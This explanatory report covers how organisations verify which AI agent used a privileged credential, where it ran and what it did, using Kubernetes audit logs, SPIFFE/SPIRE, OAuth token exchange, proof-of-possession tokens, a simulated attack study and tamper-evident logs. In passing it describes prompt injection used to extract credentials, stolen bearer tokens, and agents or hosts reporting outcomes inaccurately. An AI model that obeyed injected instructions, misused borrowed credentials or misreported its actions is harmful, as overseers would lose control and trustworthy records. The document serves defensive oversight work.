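# Verifying where and how AI agents run under privileged credentials

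## What is there to verify when an AI agent holds privileged access?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. A tool can be a command line, a database query or a call to another company's service. Many agents work with privileged credentials, which are keys, tokens or certificates that let the holder change systems, read restricted data or grant access to others. Verifying that access means establishing which agent used a credential, when, on which machine, in what place and for whose purpose. Security teams have asked similar questions about staff and ordinary programs for decades.

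Practice is some way behind. Postman, which makes tools for working with APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. A quarter of the organisations already had agents calling their APIs in production, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026), while about four in ten respondents had not settled how an agent should identify itself or what credentials it should hold. Another three in ten treat an agent like any ordinary program and give it no separate login. Fewer than a quarter keep a list of the agents they run. Standards bodies are also at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026)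 mostly put questions to industry, including whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware.

### One request from end to end

Suppose a company runs its online shop on a production cluster, a group of machines in Frankfurt managed with the open-source system Kubernetes. Every request to inspect or change the cluster goes to one program, the API server. The company's infrastructure agent is allowed to make changes to the cluster that an engineer requests. An engineer in Munich asks it to double the number of running copies of the checkout service before a sale.

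1. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, receives the engineer's request. It adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model host.
2. The model host, a machine run by the model company, computes an output. The output is only text, in this case a call for a command that reads the checkout service's present settings. The model has no connection of its own to the cluster.
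3. The harness runs the command on the execution host, a rented machine in Dublin, and returns the result to the model host. This loop repeats, perhaps a dozen times, until the output contains a finished change.
4. The engineer reads the proposed change and approves it.
5. The execution host sends the change to the API server with a credential attached. The API server checks the credential, looks up what its holder may do, makes the change and writes an entry in its audit log.

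The approval step exists because the company treats proposing a change and applying it as separate permissions. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this arrangement for infrastructure agents in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He also recommends that each request carry both the agent's identity and the engineer's, so that the agent can do only what both of them may do and the logs show both names. He rules out lending the agent the engineer's login, since nobody could then tell her actions from the agent's.

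Agent systems store credentials in different places. In the simplest design, the credential is on the execution host, where any command the agent runs can access it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its hosted agent service with code and credentials in one container. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input could then obtain the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic later moved credentials for outside tools into a vault, from which a proxy fetches them when a call goes out. This protects the credentials but can make verification harder. Thakker points out that if several agents share one credential behind the proxy, they look identical in the logs.

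### Three answers to "where"

The question of where the infrastructure agent ran has at least three correct answers: the location of the model host, that of the execution host, and the network address from which the request reached the cluster. These can be in three different countries and belong to three different companies.

The location where a model runs can change from one request to the next. By default, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*, inference (the computing of the model's output) may run in any available geography. A customer can restrict it to the United States for 1.1 times the standard price on current models. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers similar worldwide routing for the models it hosts. According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, requests may go to commercial data-centre regions around the world, while the log entries stay in the region where the customer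 made the request. Even the permission check for the globally routed model receives "unspecified" instead of the destination region. An auditor therefore can't tell where a request was processed from where its log entry is stored, but AWS documents a field inside each entry that gives the processing region.

The execution host is a separate choice. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option that keeps the agent loop on Anthropic's infrastructure while the tools execute on the customer's own machines or at a provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. The harness and the commands then run in different places, so a full account of where the agent runs must include both. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* contrasts this split with OpenAI's local execution, which does not separate the two in the same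 way. The product's name alone may therefore not show where an agent's harness runs.

The network address is the only location the cluster can observe directly, and it is weak evidence of the other two. The API server keeps a list of source addresses for each request, but according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the client can set all but the last to any value. The last is the address at the other end of the connection, which may belong to a proxy or even to the model company. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists fixed ranges from which its services send outbound requests, including tool calls to external servers, so a system reached that way would log an Anthropic address whatever country the engineer was in.

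Which of the three matters most depends on who is asking. A data-protection officer will care most about the model host, because it receives the text of the request, including any confidential data. Someone cleaning up after a break-in will look first at the execution host, which holds files and stray credentials.

### Five facts an organisation wants

Location is one of five facts that would settle most disputes about what the infrastructure agent did. The table compares these facts with what the Kubernetes audit entry can record without any additions by the company.

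| Fact | In the example | In the cluster's audit entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent | The infrastructure agent, and which running copy of it | The account name behind the credential |
| In what software state | Model version, instructions, harness and tools, all as the company approved them | A program name that the client supplies |
| In what place | Model host, execution host, network address | Source addresses, with only the last outside the client's free choice |
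| At what time | When the engineer asked, when she approved, when the cluster changed | When the request arrived and when each stage of handling took place |
| Doing what, for whom | Doubling the checkout service, for the engineer in Munich | The action and its object, and the engineer only if her identity came with the request |

The right-hand column is good on the action and the time, thin on the agent and nearly empty on its software.

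"Which agent" is also ambiguous. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate four things that people conflate under the word "identity": the trained model; the configured agent, with its instructions and tool permissions; the workload, which is a single running process; and the authority delegated by a person or organisation. A thousand processes can share one configuration. Workload identity is issued to a running program on evidence of what it is and where it runs. It distinguishes those processes from one another but doesn't establish what any of them will do next.

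The main technique for verifying software state is remote attestation, in which a machine gives a distant verifier signed evidence of its hardware and software. No technique for verifying purpose is as well developed. The command that doubles the checkout service is the same whether the engineer asked for it or an attacker planted the idea in a document the agent had read. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions but leave the question open.

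### Records and proofs

A record is something somebody wrote down, while a proof, as used here, is something a verifier can check without trusting the party it describes. This distinction follows the security term non-repudiation. IEEE's *Non-repudiation* explains the term through a third party who was not present when the action occurred and trusts neither side, but must still be able to verify the evidence.

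Most of what organisations hold about agents consists of records, and some are more reliable than others. Anthropic returns a field with the geography where inference ran, but the customer has to take Anthropic's word for it. The timestamps in the cluster's log are more reliable because the API server generates them rather than the agent, although a cluster administrator might still be able to edit the file. The program name in the audit entry is the least reliable, because the client supplies it and, according to the Kubernetes documentation, it "must not be trusted".

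Proofs depend largely on two operations. The first is hashing, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 gives 256 bits, according to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, and changing one bit of the input gives a very different result. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result, one of the properties that NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry requires. If the company stores the hash of the change that the engineer approved, anyone can later compute the hash of the change that reached the cluster and compare the two.

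However, a hash doesn't show who made it. Digital signatures serve that purpose. The signer signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. NIST's *digital signature* entry says this protects authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, so a signed message is still readable. A valid signature on the engineer's approval is evidence that someone with her private key approved exactly that text.

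A valid signature shows that whoever signed the data had the private key, but not that they were its owner. NIST's *non-repudiation* entry describes the origin of the data as an entity in possession of the key, and a thief who has copied the key can produce signatures that verify as well as the owner's. A signature also doesn't make a statement true. A model company could sign "this request ran in the United States" when the request ran in Singapore, and the signature would still verify. The customer would have proof of what the company claimed, which is useful in court, but not of where the request ran. We should therefore ask which statement each technique proves, and whom we must still trust for the rest.

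### Tokens, service accounts and least privilege

The credential in the example is a token, a string the execution host sends with its request. A Kubernetes token contains an account name, usually with an expiry time and an intended audience, and is signed by the issuer. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* lists what the API server checks: the token's signature, whether it has expired, whether the objects it refers to are still valid, whether its validity period has begun, and its audience. None of the listed checks identifies the sender, so the token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it, including someone who copied it.

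Other stored secrets have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes how an outside AI agent signed in under a company's service identity with a secret leaked in public code. Because the infrastructure agent runs outside the cluster, teams are tempted to store a token for it that never expires. The Kubernetes project advises against this and offers short-lived tokens instead. These give a thief less time to use a stolen token, but until the token expires, the log entry is the same whether the agent or the thief uses it.

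The name inside the token belongs to a service account, a non-human account that gives a program its own identity. These accounts long predate agents and are very common. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one. Service accounts are also easy to share by accident. Kubernetes creates an account called "default" in every namespace (a named division of the cluster), and any program deployed there without its own account uses the default. Two agents deployed this way in the same namespace would appear in the log under one name.

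The account's permissions should follow least privilege. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines this as restricting users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the minimum access necessary for their assigned tasks. In Kubernetes, an administrator writes a role that lists the permitted actions and binds it to the account. A role for the infrastructure agent might allow it only to change the number of copies of the shop's services.

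### How an agent differs from a script and from an employee

That role is harder to write for an agent than for the programs that service accounts were made for. A nightly backup script makes only the calls written into its code, so a reviewer can read the code, list the calls and grant those. Any other activity under that account is a sign of trouble. No such list exists for the infrastructure agent, because the model chooses the commands during the task. It may choose differently tomorrow for the same request, since identical inputs can produce different outputs. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege when the required actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

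The role is still useful. If it forbids deleting a database, the API server will refuse the deletion no matter how the agent arrived at the request. The difficulty is with the actions the role allows, because the administrator has to guess which permissions to grant and will probably grant too many. Michael Scott, chief information security officer at Immuta, makes the related point in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that agents can find routes to a result that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions.

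An agent that exercises judgement within a role is only partly comparable to an employee, who is one person, in one place, with a continuous working life. Anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can copy them and run many instances at once, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without binding it to hardware. Anthropic advertises that one partner provider can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (the isolated environments in which agents execute code) at once. Another can pause a sandbox and restore it later with its full state. In Anthropic's own design, if a harness crashes, a new one reads the session log and resumes from the last event.

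For the infrastructure agent, this means that forty copies could be running under one account name in two countries at once without anything being wrong. One task could begin on a machine in Dublin on Friday and finish on a different machine on Monday. Scott adds that an agent may work for several employees with different permissions, or create another agent to take over part of a task, which raises access decisions that nobody had considered at the start. Methods for catching insiders, the people who misuse access they were legitimately given, rely heavily on the assumption that an identity belongs to one person who can answer for it. An agent has no legal standing, and its authority always comes from a person or an organisation, so a log that ends at the agent's name does not identify anyone who could be held responsible.

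## How can an organisation tell which agent used a credential?

A system that receives a request can log only what the caller presents and what the system can observe about the connection. If two agents present the same key, an investigator may never be able to tell from that log alone which one made the request. The login method an organisation chooses for its agents therefore determines much of what an investigator can find out later.

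### What each arrangement leaves in the log

Suppose a request cuts the shop's checkout service to zero running copies, so customers can't pay. An investigator looks up the request in the cluster's audit log.

If the infrastructure agent works under the Munich engineer's login, the entry contains only her name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) notes that the two can't be told apart in any downstream log either. (Oswal and Cadeddu both work for Aurite AI, which builds software for governing agents.) The arrangement is common because it is convenient. A developer starts an agent on her laptop, and it runs with her account and all her permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), a post on weak identity practices in agent deployments, warns that running agents this way undermines non-repudiation and makes it hard to keep a central register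 of agents. The laptop may hold other evidence, such as the harness's own log, but an agent running under her account can usually edit those files.

If the company's agents share one service credential, the entry contains an account name such as `automation`. This points to a program rather than a person if nobody has copied the key. If eleven agents use that key, the investigator must narrow down eleven candidates by time and network address. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right.

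A log entry is most informative when it records both the agent's own identity and the requester's. An investigator can then see, for example, that an infrastructure agent made a change on an engineer's authority, and can ask the engineer whether she requested it.

| Arrangement | Name in the log | What stays open | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The engineer | Whether she or the agent acted | Lock the engineer out as well |
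| Shared service credential | `automation` | Which agent acted, and for whom | Stop every agent that uses the key |
| Own identity plus requester's | The infrastructure agent, for the engineer | Whether she asked for this particular change | Withdraw one identity |

### How SPIRE issues an identity

A newly started process has to show what it is before it holds any credential. Putting a password on the machine for that purpose would create another secret to steal. The most widely discussed alternative is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for workload identity, used with SPIRE, which implements it. Booth and colleagues list both among the standards that NIST may apply to agents.

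SPIFFE defines a format for names, such as `spiffe://shop.example/agents/infrastructure`, and a signed document that carries the name, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). An SVID is either an X.509 certificate, the kind that secure websites use, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text. SPIRE consists of a central server and a small program on each machine. In SPIRE this program is called an "agent", but this report uses "node program" to avoid confusion with AI agents. For the infrastructure agent on its rented machine in Dublin, the process works as follows.

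1. **Registration.** An administrator enters the agent's SPIFFE name on the server in advance. The entry also states which machines may host the agent and which properties, called selectors, its process must have. These might be a certain operating-system user and the hash of the harness's program file.
2. **Node attestation.** The node program in Dublin starts up and sends the server evidence of which machine it is on. A cloud provider may sign an identity document for each machine it rents out, and other machines can use a security chip (a TPM) or a single-use token. The server checks the evidence and gives the node program an identity of its own. It then sends over the entries that this machine may host.
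3. **Workload attestation.** The harness starts and asks the node program for an identity over a local connection. It sends neither a password nor a name. The node program asks the operating system which process is at the other end, and looks up that process's user and program file. On a Kubernetes machine it can also look up the namespace, service account and container image.
4. **Matching.** The node program compares these properties with the registered entries. The process must have every selector in an entry to qualify for its name, and a process that matches no entry gets no identity.
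5. **Issue.** The node program creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the server, which signs a certificate tying it to the SPIFFE name. The harness receives the certificate and the private key. SPIRE's default lifetime for such a certificate is one hour. (To save time, the node program usually obtains certificates before any process asks.)
6. **Renewal.** Roughly halfway through that lifetime, the node program obtains a new certificate with a new key and passes both to the harness. If the administrator has deleted the entry, no renewal comes and the identity lapses.

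When the harness later connects to another system, it uses the private key to prove that the certificate is its own. Oswal and Cadeddu stress that the agent's name should come from this step, not from text in the request. If a server accepts the name in the request, the agent can choose its own name.

The certificate is good evidence that a process with the registered properties was running on a recognised machine. But anyone who can write entries on the SPIRE server can give the infrastructure agent's name to a different program, and someone who takes full control of the Dublin machine can obtain every identity that the machine may host. The hash covers the harness's program file, but not the instructions that the harness loads later or the model, which runs on another company's computers.

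### Adding the person's name

The certificate identifies the agent but not the engineer it is working for. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving programs limited access, has an extension for identifying both, called token exchange and defined in the internet standard RFC 8693.

When the engineer starts the task, the harness receives a token that represents her. Before it contacts the cluster, it sends two tokens to the company's login service. Hers is the subject token, and the agent's own (its JWT from SPIRE, for instance) is the actor token. The harness asks for a new token that is valid only at the cluster and only for changing the number of checkout copies. The login service checks both tokens, and whether this agent may act for this engineer. Her token can itself carry a claim, `may_act`, that states who may do so. If everything is in order, the login service signs and returns something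 like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "production-cluster",
  "sub": "engineer-munich",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/infrastructure" },
  "scope": "checkout:scale",
  "iat": 1795600800,
  "exp": 1795601100,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<hash of the agent's public key>" }
}
```

The `sub` line identifies the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using, and the `act` line identifies the actor, the party using that authority. The token expires 300 seconds after issue. RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the subject. A system that receives such a token can't distinguish the agent from the engineer, which is the same problem a borrowed login creates, despite the better cryptography.

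Even a token that names both the engineer and the agent can leave a log that doesn't identify the agent. When Kubernetes accepts tokens from an outside login service, it conventionally takes the account name from `sub`. Unless an administrator also maps the actor into the log entry, the log will contain only the engineer's name, as it would if the agent had used her login.

The login service's signature shows only that the harness presented valid tokens for both the engineer and the agent. It doesn't show that the engineer asked for this change. If the harness keeps her token all afternoon, it can exchange the token to do things she never intended.

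Asking a user to approve each step helps only while she reads the requests. People who see constant approval requests learn to click "allow", and their approvals lose value as evidence. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send a victim so many login prompts that they eventually accept one. NIST adds that an agent able to ask its user for more information could also ask for her password and then impersonate her.

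### Stopping a copied token

*EPOP* (2026), a draft internet standard, explains that OAuth tokens are bearer tokens by default. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so naming both parties in the token doesn't stop a thief from using it. NIST reports that keys and tokens are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs.

The `cnf` line in the example addresses this by tying the token to a key pair. It contains the hash of the public key, and the private key stays on the execution host. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Bradley, Lodderstedt and colleagues, 2023) defines one way to use the key pair. For every request, the harness uses the private key to sign a proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving server verifies the signature, then checks that the public key in the proof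 matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this request, and it can keep a list of identifiers to refuse any proof it has already received.

A thief who copied only the token can't produce such a proof. A thief who also copied an old proof gains little, because each proof works for only one request method and address and expires quickly. Connections that use X.509 certificates give much the same protection, because the caller must use its private key to open them.

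However, malware on the execution host may be able to copy the private key or use it there to sign new proofs. Keeping the key inside a security chip makes it harder to copy but doesn't stop malware from using it on the host. The receiving server also has to carry out the checks. A server that ignores the `cnf` line will accept the token from anyone who has it, as the shop's cluster does with its own service-account tokens. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

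### Services that accept only a stored key

Many outside services still expect a fixed API key. Companies can keep that key away from the agent by storing it in a credential proxy, as Anthropic does in its hosted agent service. Whether the log can still identify the agent then depends on how the proxy handles requests from different agents.

Ideally, each agent connects to the proxy with its own certificate. The proxy identifies the agent, checks whether it may make the call, adds the company's stored key and forwards the request. The outside service logs only that key, so only the proxy's log shows which agent made the call. An investigator can easily match entries in the two logs if both record the same request number. Matching by timestamp alone is unreliable when many agents make calls in the same second. If the proxy accepts calls from anything on the internal network, neither log identifies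 the agent.

Project Navi LLC, a small company that answered NIST's questions about agent identity, proposed a stricter separation for software-development agents. Its design puts the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers. This helps attribution because every privileged action has to pass through a point the agent doesn't control, where the broker can record the agent's identity.

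### Does workload identity suit agents?

Supporters mostly begin with the problem of stolen keys. With SPIRE, the Dublin machine no longer stores a password that works for months, so there is less to leak. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further, proposing that each agent's short-lived identity include verifiable claims about its current code and model, which would be rechecked at every critical operation. According to the Coalition, audit trails would then tie each action unambiguously to an agent and its claims, and operators could quickly isolate an altered agent.

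The claim about stored secrets seems right for the agent itself, but some secrets move elsewhere. The SPIRE server still has a signing key, and proxies still hold API keys for outside services. This leaves fewer places to defend, but a thief who got access to the signing key could create any identity in the company. The word "unambiguously" is harder to accept, and critics have three relevant objections.

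Workload identity distinguishes copies of the same agent only if somebody configures it to. A common Kubernetes set-up builds the SPIFFE name from the namespace and the service account, so forty copies of an agent running under one service account all have the same name. Their certificates don't reliably distinguish them either, because SPIRE's node program keeps one certificate and key per entry. Two copies on the same machine that match the same entry receive the same pair.

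Administrators can put a unique identifier for each copy into the name. SPIRE supports this, but it requires many more entries, and access rules must cover a whole group of names. For agents inside a cluster, Kubernetes tokens can also identify the pod (the unit in which it runs containers), and the API server can include the pod's name in its audit entry. Neither method can tell tasks apart when one process handles several at once for different people. SPIRE identifies processes, so the harness has to supply a task number, and the company has to trust the harness to supply the right one.

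**Sub-agents.** Suppose the infrastructure agent passes part of its task to a database agent, which then calls a backup agent. *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, from NHIMG, an industry group on non-human identity, argues that accountability and permissions can fragment in such a chain because OAuth's on-behalf-of patterns mainly cover one party acting for another. If the sub-agents run inside the first agent's process, the problem starts even earlier, because SPIRE detects only one process.

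RFC 8693 offers a partial answer by letting each agent exchange the token it received for a new one, whose `act` claim can contain an earlier `act` claim. The backup agent's token would then list the backup agent as the current actor, with the database agent and the infrastructure agent nested within, and the engineer still as subject. But under the standard, the earlier actors are only informational, and systems must not base access decisions on them. The format also does not require each new token to carry fewer permissions than the last. Otsuka and colleagues consider the lack of a deployed standard for verifying such chains the central gap in accountability. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification under development that is meant to carry the context of an authorisation along the chain and narrow it at each step.

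An agent with a valid certificate can still cause harm, and the agent that took the checkout service down may have had one. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose own product builds on workload identity, agree that workload identity is necessary but not sufficient when the caller chooses its own actions.

Oswal and Cadeddu propose adding a decision before each action takes effect. The agent presents its identity to a policy service, which permits or refuses the request based on its details. A rule could allow the infrastructure agent to change the number of checkout copies but never to set it below three. A network rule that only lets the agent reach the cluster can't express this. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge the drawbacks: every action waits for the policy service, each workload needs an extra helper program, and agents can't act if the service fails. They describe private pilots and report no measured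 outcomes.

This reply seems largely correct to the extent that someone can write the rule in advance. The objection then applies mainly to people who expect an agent's identity to determine what it is authorised to do. A bigger problem for attribution is that all of these checks begin when an agent presents itself, as Oswal and Cadeddu note. An employee who starts an unregistered agent under her own login therefore bypasses them.

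### A simulated test of the layers

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tried to measure how much each layer of checking adds. They built a simulated federation of eight organisations, each with five agents that handled student records, and used two of the organisations in the attack tests. They tested 14 attacks, each in five wordings, and ran each wording three times on each of five models, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models decided by majority vote whether the system had stopped the attack.

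Four checks were added one at a time. The first required each request to carry a signature from the agent's key, and the second required a valid certificate from a recognised organisation. The third compared the agent's model, its standing instructions and a tool with approved versions. The fourth applied a set of rules to each database call. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the system stopped the attack, for six of the 14 attacks and for all 14 together.

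| Attack | No checks | + key | + certificate | + software | + call rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Certificate from an unrecognised issuer | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Different model swapped in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Outside organisation orders a change to records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
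| One request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| All 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

The results support the critics' point about conduct. Requiring a key raised the overall figure by only six points, nearly all of it from the single attack by an outsider without credentials. The swapped model passed both identity checks every time because the agent's key and certificate had not changed. Prompt injection succeeded about as often at the end as at the start. Ordinary tasks succeeded 91% of the time without the checks and 92% with them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

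The rise from 43% to 84% is an average over attacks that Nguyen and Husain chose, so a different mix would give a different number. For three attacks, they ran only the baseline and the deciding step, and filled in the other columns by reasoning. On the 11 attacks they tested in every column, the figure rose from 40% to 80%. Where no check targets the attack, they treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test. The tested models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are well behind what companies now deploy. This matters most for the "no checks" column, where only the model's own refusal stops an attack.

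The simulation never tested a real theft, which is its largest limitation for identifying who used a credential. The certificate labelled as stolen came from an issuer outside the federation. The whole federation ran in a single process that both created and checked each signature, so nobody tried to use a certificate without its key. Nguyen and Husain say their design can't by itself detect a stolen private key. The software check also relies on the agent's host to report which model and instructions the agent is running, and a compromised host could falsely report the approved ones.

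### Where NIST's project stands

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is the US body most likely to turn these parts into common guidance. It builds example systems from commercial products and publishes how it built them. Booth and colleagues wrote their concept paper for the NCCoE in February 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses and describes the NCCoE demonstration of agent identity as still planned.

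The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, nevertheless announces a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now writes in place of "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) traces the change to a September 2026 executive order that prescribed the term for federal agencies.

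In late October, Harold Booth and three co-authors followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update, under its ten principles each agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

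The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with example implementations and build details from its laboratory. The initial work described in the concept paper covers agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues left identifying outside agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage.

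## What should be logged, and how can the log be trusted?

An agent's identity helps an investigator only if a system recorded it with the action and nobody has altered the entry since. Several systems handle each request an agent makes, and most can log it. Each log covers a different part of the event, so an organisation has to decide which logs to keep and how to connect them.

### Six layers of record

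Suppose the infrastructure agent raises the checkout service from 6 running copies to 12. Six kinds of log can record part of this change.

| Layer | What it can record here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider (the company's login service) | The engineer's login and the token it issued to the agent | What the agent did with the token |
| Cloud control plane (the interface for renting and configuring machines) | Who started the Dublin machine, changed its permissions or switched off its logging | Commands inside the machine |
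| Target application (the cluster's API server) | The change that arrived, the account name, the time and the response | Why the agent sent it |
| Host and network sensors | Programs, files and connections on the Dublin machine | The content of encrypted traffic, and who asked for a command |
| Harness | Each tool call, its parameters, its result and the engineer's approval | What a command does after it starts |
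| Model transcript | The text that went to the model and the text that came back, with any visible reasoning | Whether the commands ran, and with what effect |

Some of these gaps appear only when one command sets off others. If the agent runs a deployment script, the harness logs a single tool call, although the script may send forty requests to the cluster. The API server logs all forty, and a host sensor logs the programs the script started. In other cases the API server's log is the less detailed one. When an authorised caller opens a shell (a command line) inside a running Kubernetes container, the API server logs the request to open it but not the commands the caller then types.

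Of the six layers, the transcript provides the most direct evidence of why the agent chose a command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, asks developers to log the agent's reasoning, including how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. This would help if an attacker had planted an instruction in a document, because the transcript contains both the document and the model's next output.

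A transcript is better evidence of what the model read than of why the agent acted. The reasoning in it is text the model generated, and it can leave out whatever determined the choice. Some model companies return only a summary of that reasoning.

### One log entry for the infrastructure agent

The layers are of little use together unless their entries share identifiers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a log should capture for each tool call: the instruction behind it, the authorisation in force, the inputs and outputs, the state of the delegation chain at that moment, the policy decision, and links showing which information led to which action. An entry for the change to the checkout service could look like this:

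```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-25T10:02:07.412Z",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/infrastructure",
  "instance": "infra-07",
  "requester": "engineer-munich",
  "task": "CHG-4812",
  "session": "s-91ab",
  "call": 14,
  "model": "<exact model version>",
  "config_hash": "<hash of instructions and tool list>",
  "execution_host": "dublin-03",
  "action": "set copies: 6 -> 12",
  "target": "production-cluster/shop/checkout",
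  "policy": "checkout:scale, version 9, allowed",
  "approved_hash": "<hash of the change the engineer approved>",
  "sent_hash": "<hash of the change the harness sent>",
  "result": "accepted",
  "target_audit_id": "<ID of the API server's own entry>"
}
```

The `agent` and `requester` fields come from the token described in the previous section. The `task` number comes from the company's change-tracking system, where an investigator can look up what the engineer asked for. A task may take several sessions, for example if the harness crashes and restarts, and each session contains numbered calls. If `approved_hash` and `sent_hash` differ, the harness sent something that the engineer never approved. The last field matters most for joining the layers, because it holds the audit ID that the API server gives every request. The server returns this ID with the response, so the harness can copy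 it and an investigator can use it to find the cluster's own entry.

The `policy` field includes a version because the meaning of a permission can change. If an administrator later widens `checkout:scale` to cover deleting the service, an old entry that records only the name becomes ambiguous. Oswal and Cadeddu solve this by never editing a definition in place and linking each record to the version that applied.

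An investigator has to rely on the harness for the task, session, model version and configuration hash, and on the API server for the account, action and response. Companies should therefore keep the original entries from each layer and build the joined entry from copies, so that an investigator can check the originals when two fields conflict. They should also record when the central log received each entry, because the clocks on two machines may differ enough to reverse the apparent order of events.

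The fields that link an agent's actions to the information behind them are the hardest to fill in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says they take the most resources to record and query at scale. A harness can easily log that the agent read thirty files before it acted, but it can't easily establish which of them influenced the action, because a model's output can depend on anything in its input.

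When agents from several companies work on one task, nobody has all the logs. The *Singapore Consensus* gives responsibility for keeping the logs coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that divides work among the agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes BlockA2A, a system that writes each company's records to a shared ledger so that no single company has custody of them. The ledger protects the records, but the companies still have to work out which entries belong to the same task.

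### What the agent reported and what the cluster recorded

At the end of the task, the agent tells the engineer that the checkout service now has 12 copies. This message is only model output, so if the service goes down a minute later, the API server's log entry is much better evidence, because it records the number the server received. If that number was 0, the investigator can follow the audit ID back to the harness log to see whether the model proposed 0, or whether it proposed 12 and something on the execution host changed the request.

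Even an entry with the right number doesn't show that 12 copies are running. The API server accepts a desired number, and other parts of the cluster then try to start the copies, which may fail if, for example, the machines have run out of memory. To confirm that the copies started, the investigator needs the cluster's later status or the shop's own monitoring.

An agent can also report that a request failed when it actually succeeded. If the connection breaks after the API server has made the change but before its response arrives, the harness logs an error and the agent may try again. Repeating "set the number to 12" does no harm, but repeating "add 6 copies" leaves the shop with 18 instead of 12. Only the API server's log shows that both requests succeeded.

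*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) treats anything an application reports about its own progress as untrusted. (Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security.) In this design, a rule can require a signed statement that one operation has finished before it allows the next. For example, an agent could export customer data only after a signed statement, rather than the agent's own claim, confirmed that the data had been anonymised. A faulty anonymisation tool could still sign a false statement.

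### Making changes to the log detectable

The comparison between layers fails if somebody has edited the log entries. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that conventional logs are good enough for debugging but not for settling disputes, because the party whose behaviour is in question also writes, stores and displays the record. A tamper-evident log can't prevent later edits, but it makes them detectable.

The simplest kind is a hash chain. Let `e(1)`, `e(2)` and so on be the log entries, `H` a hash function such as SHA-256, and `‖` the joining of two pieces of data end to end. Starting from a fixed value `h(0)`, the log computes one hash per entry:

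```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) ‖ e(i) )
```

Each hash depends on the current entry and the hash before it, so it depends indirectly on every earlier entry. If someone changes `e(1)`, `h(1)` changes, which changes `h(2)`, and so on to the end. An auditor who kept the original final hash can recompute the chain from the stored entries and compare the new final hash with the original.

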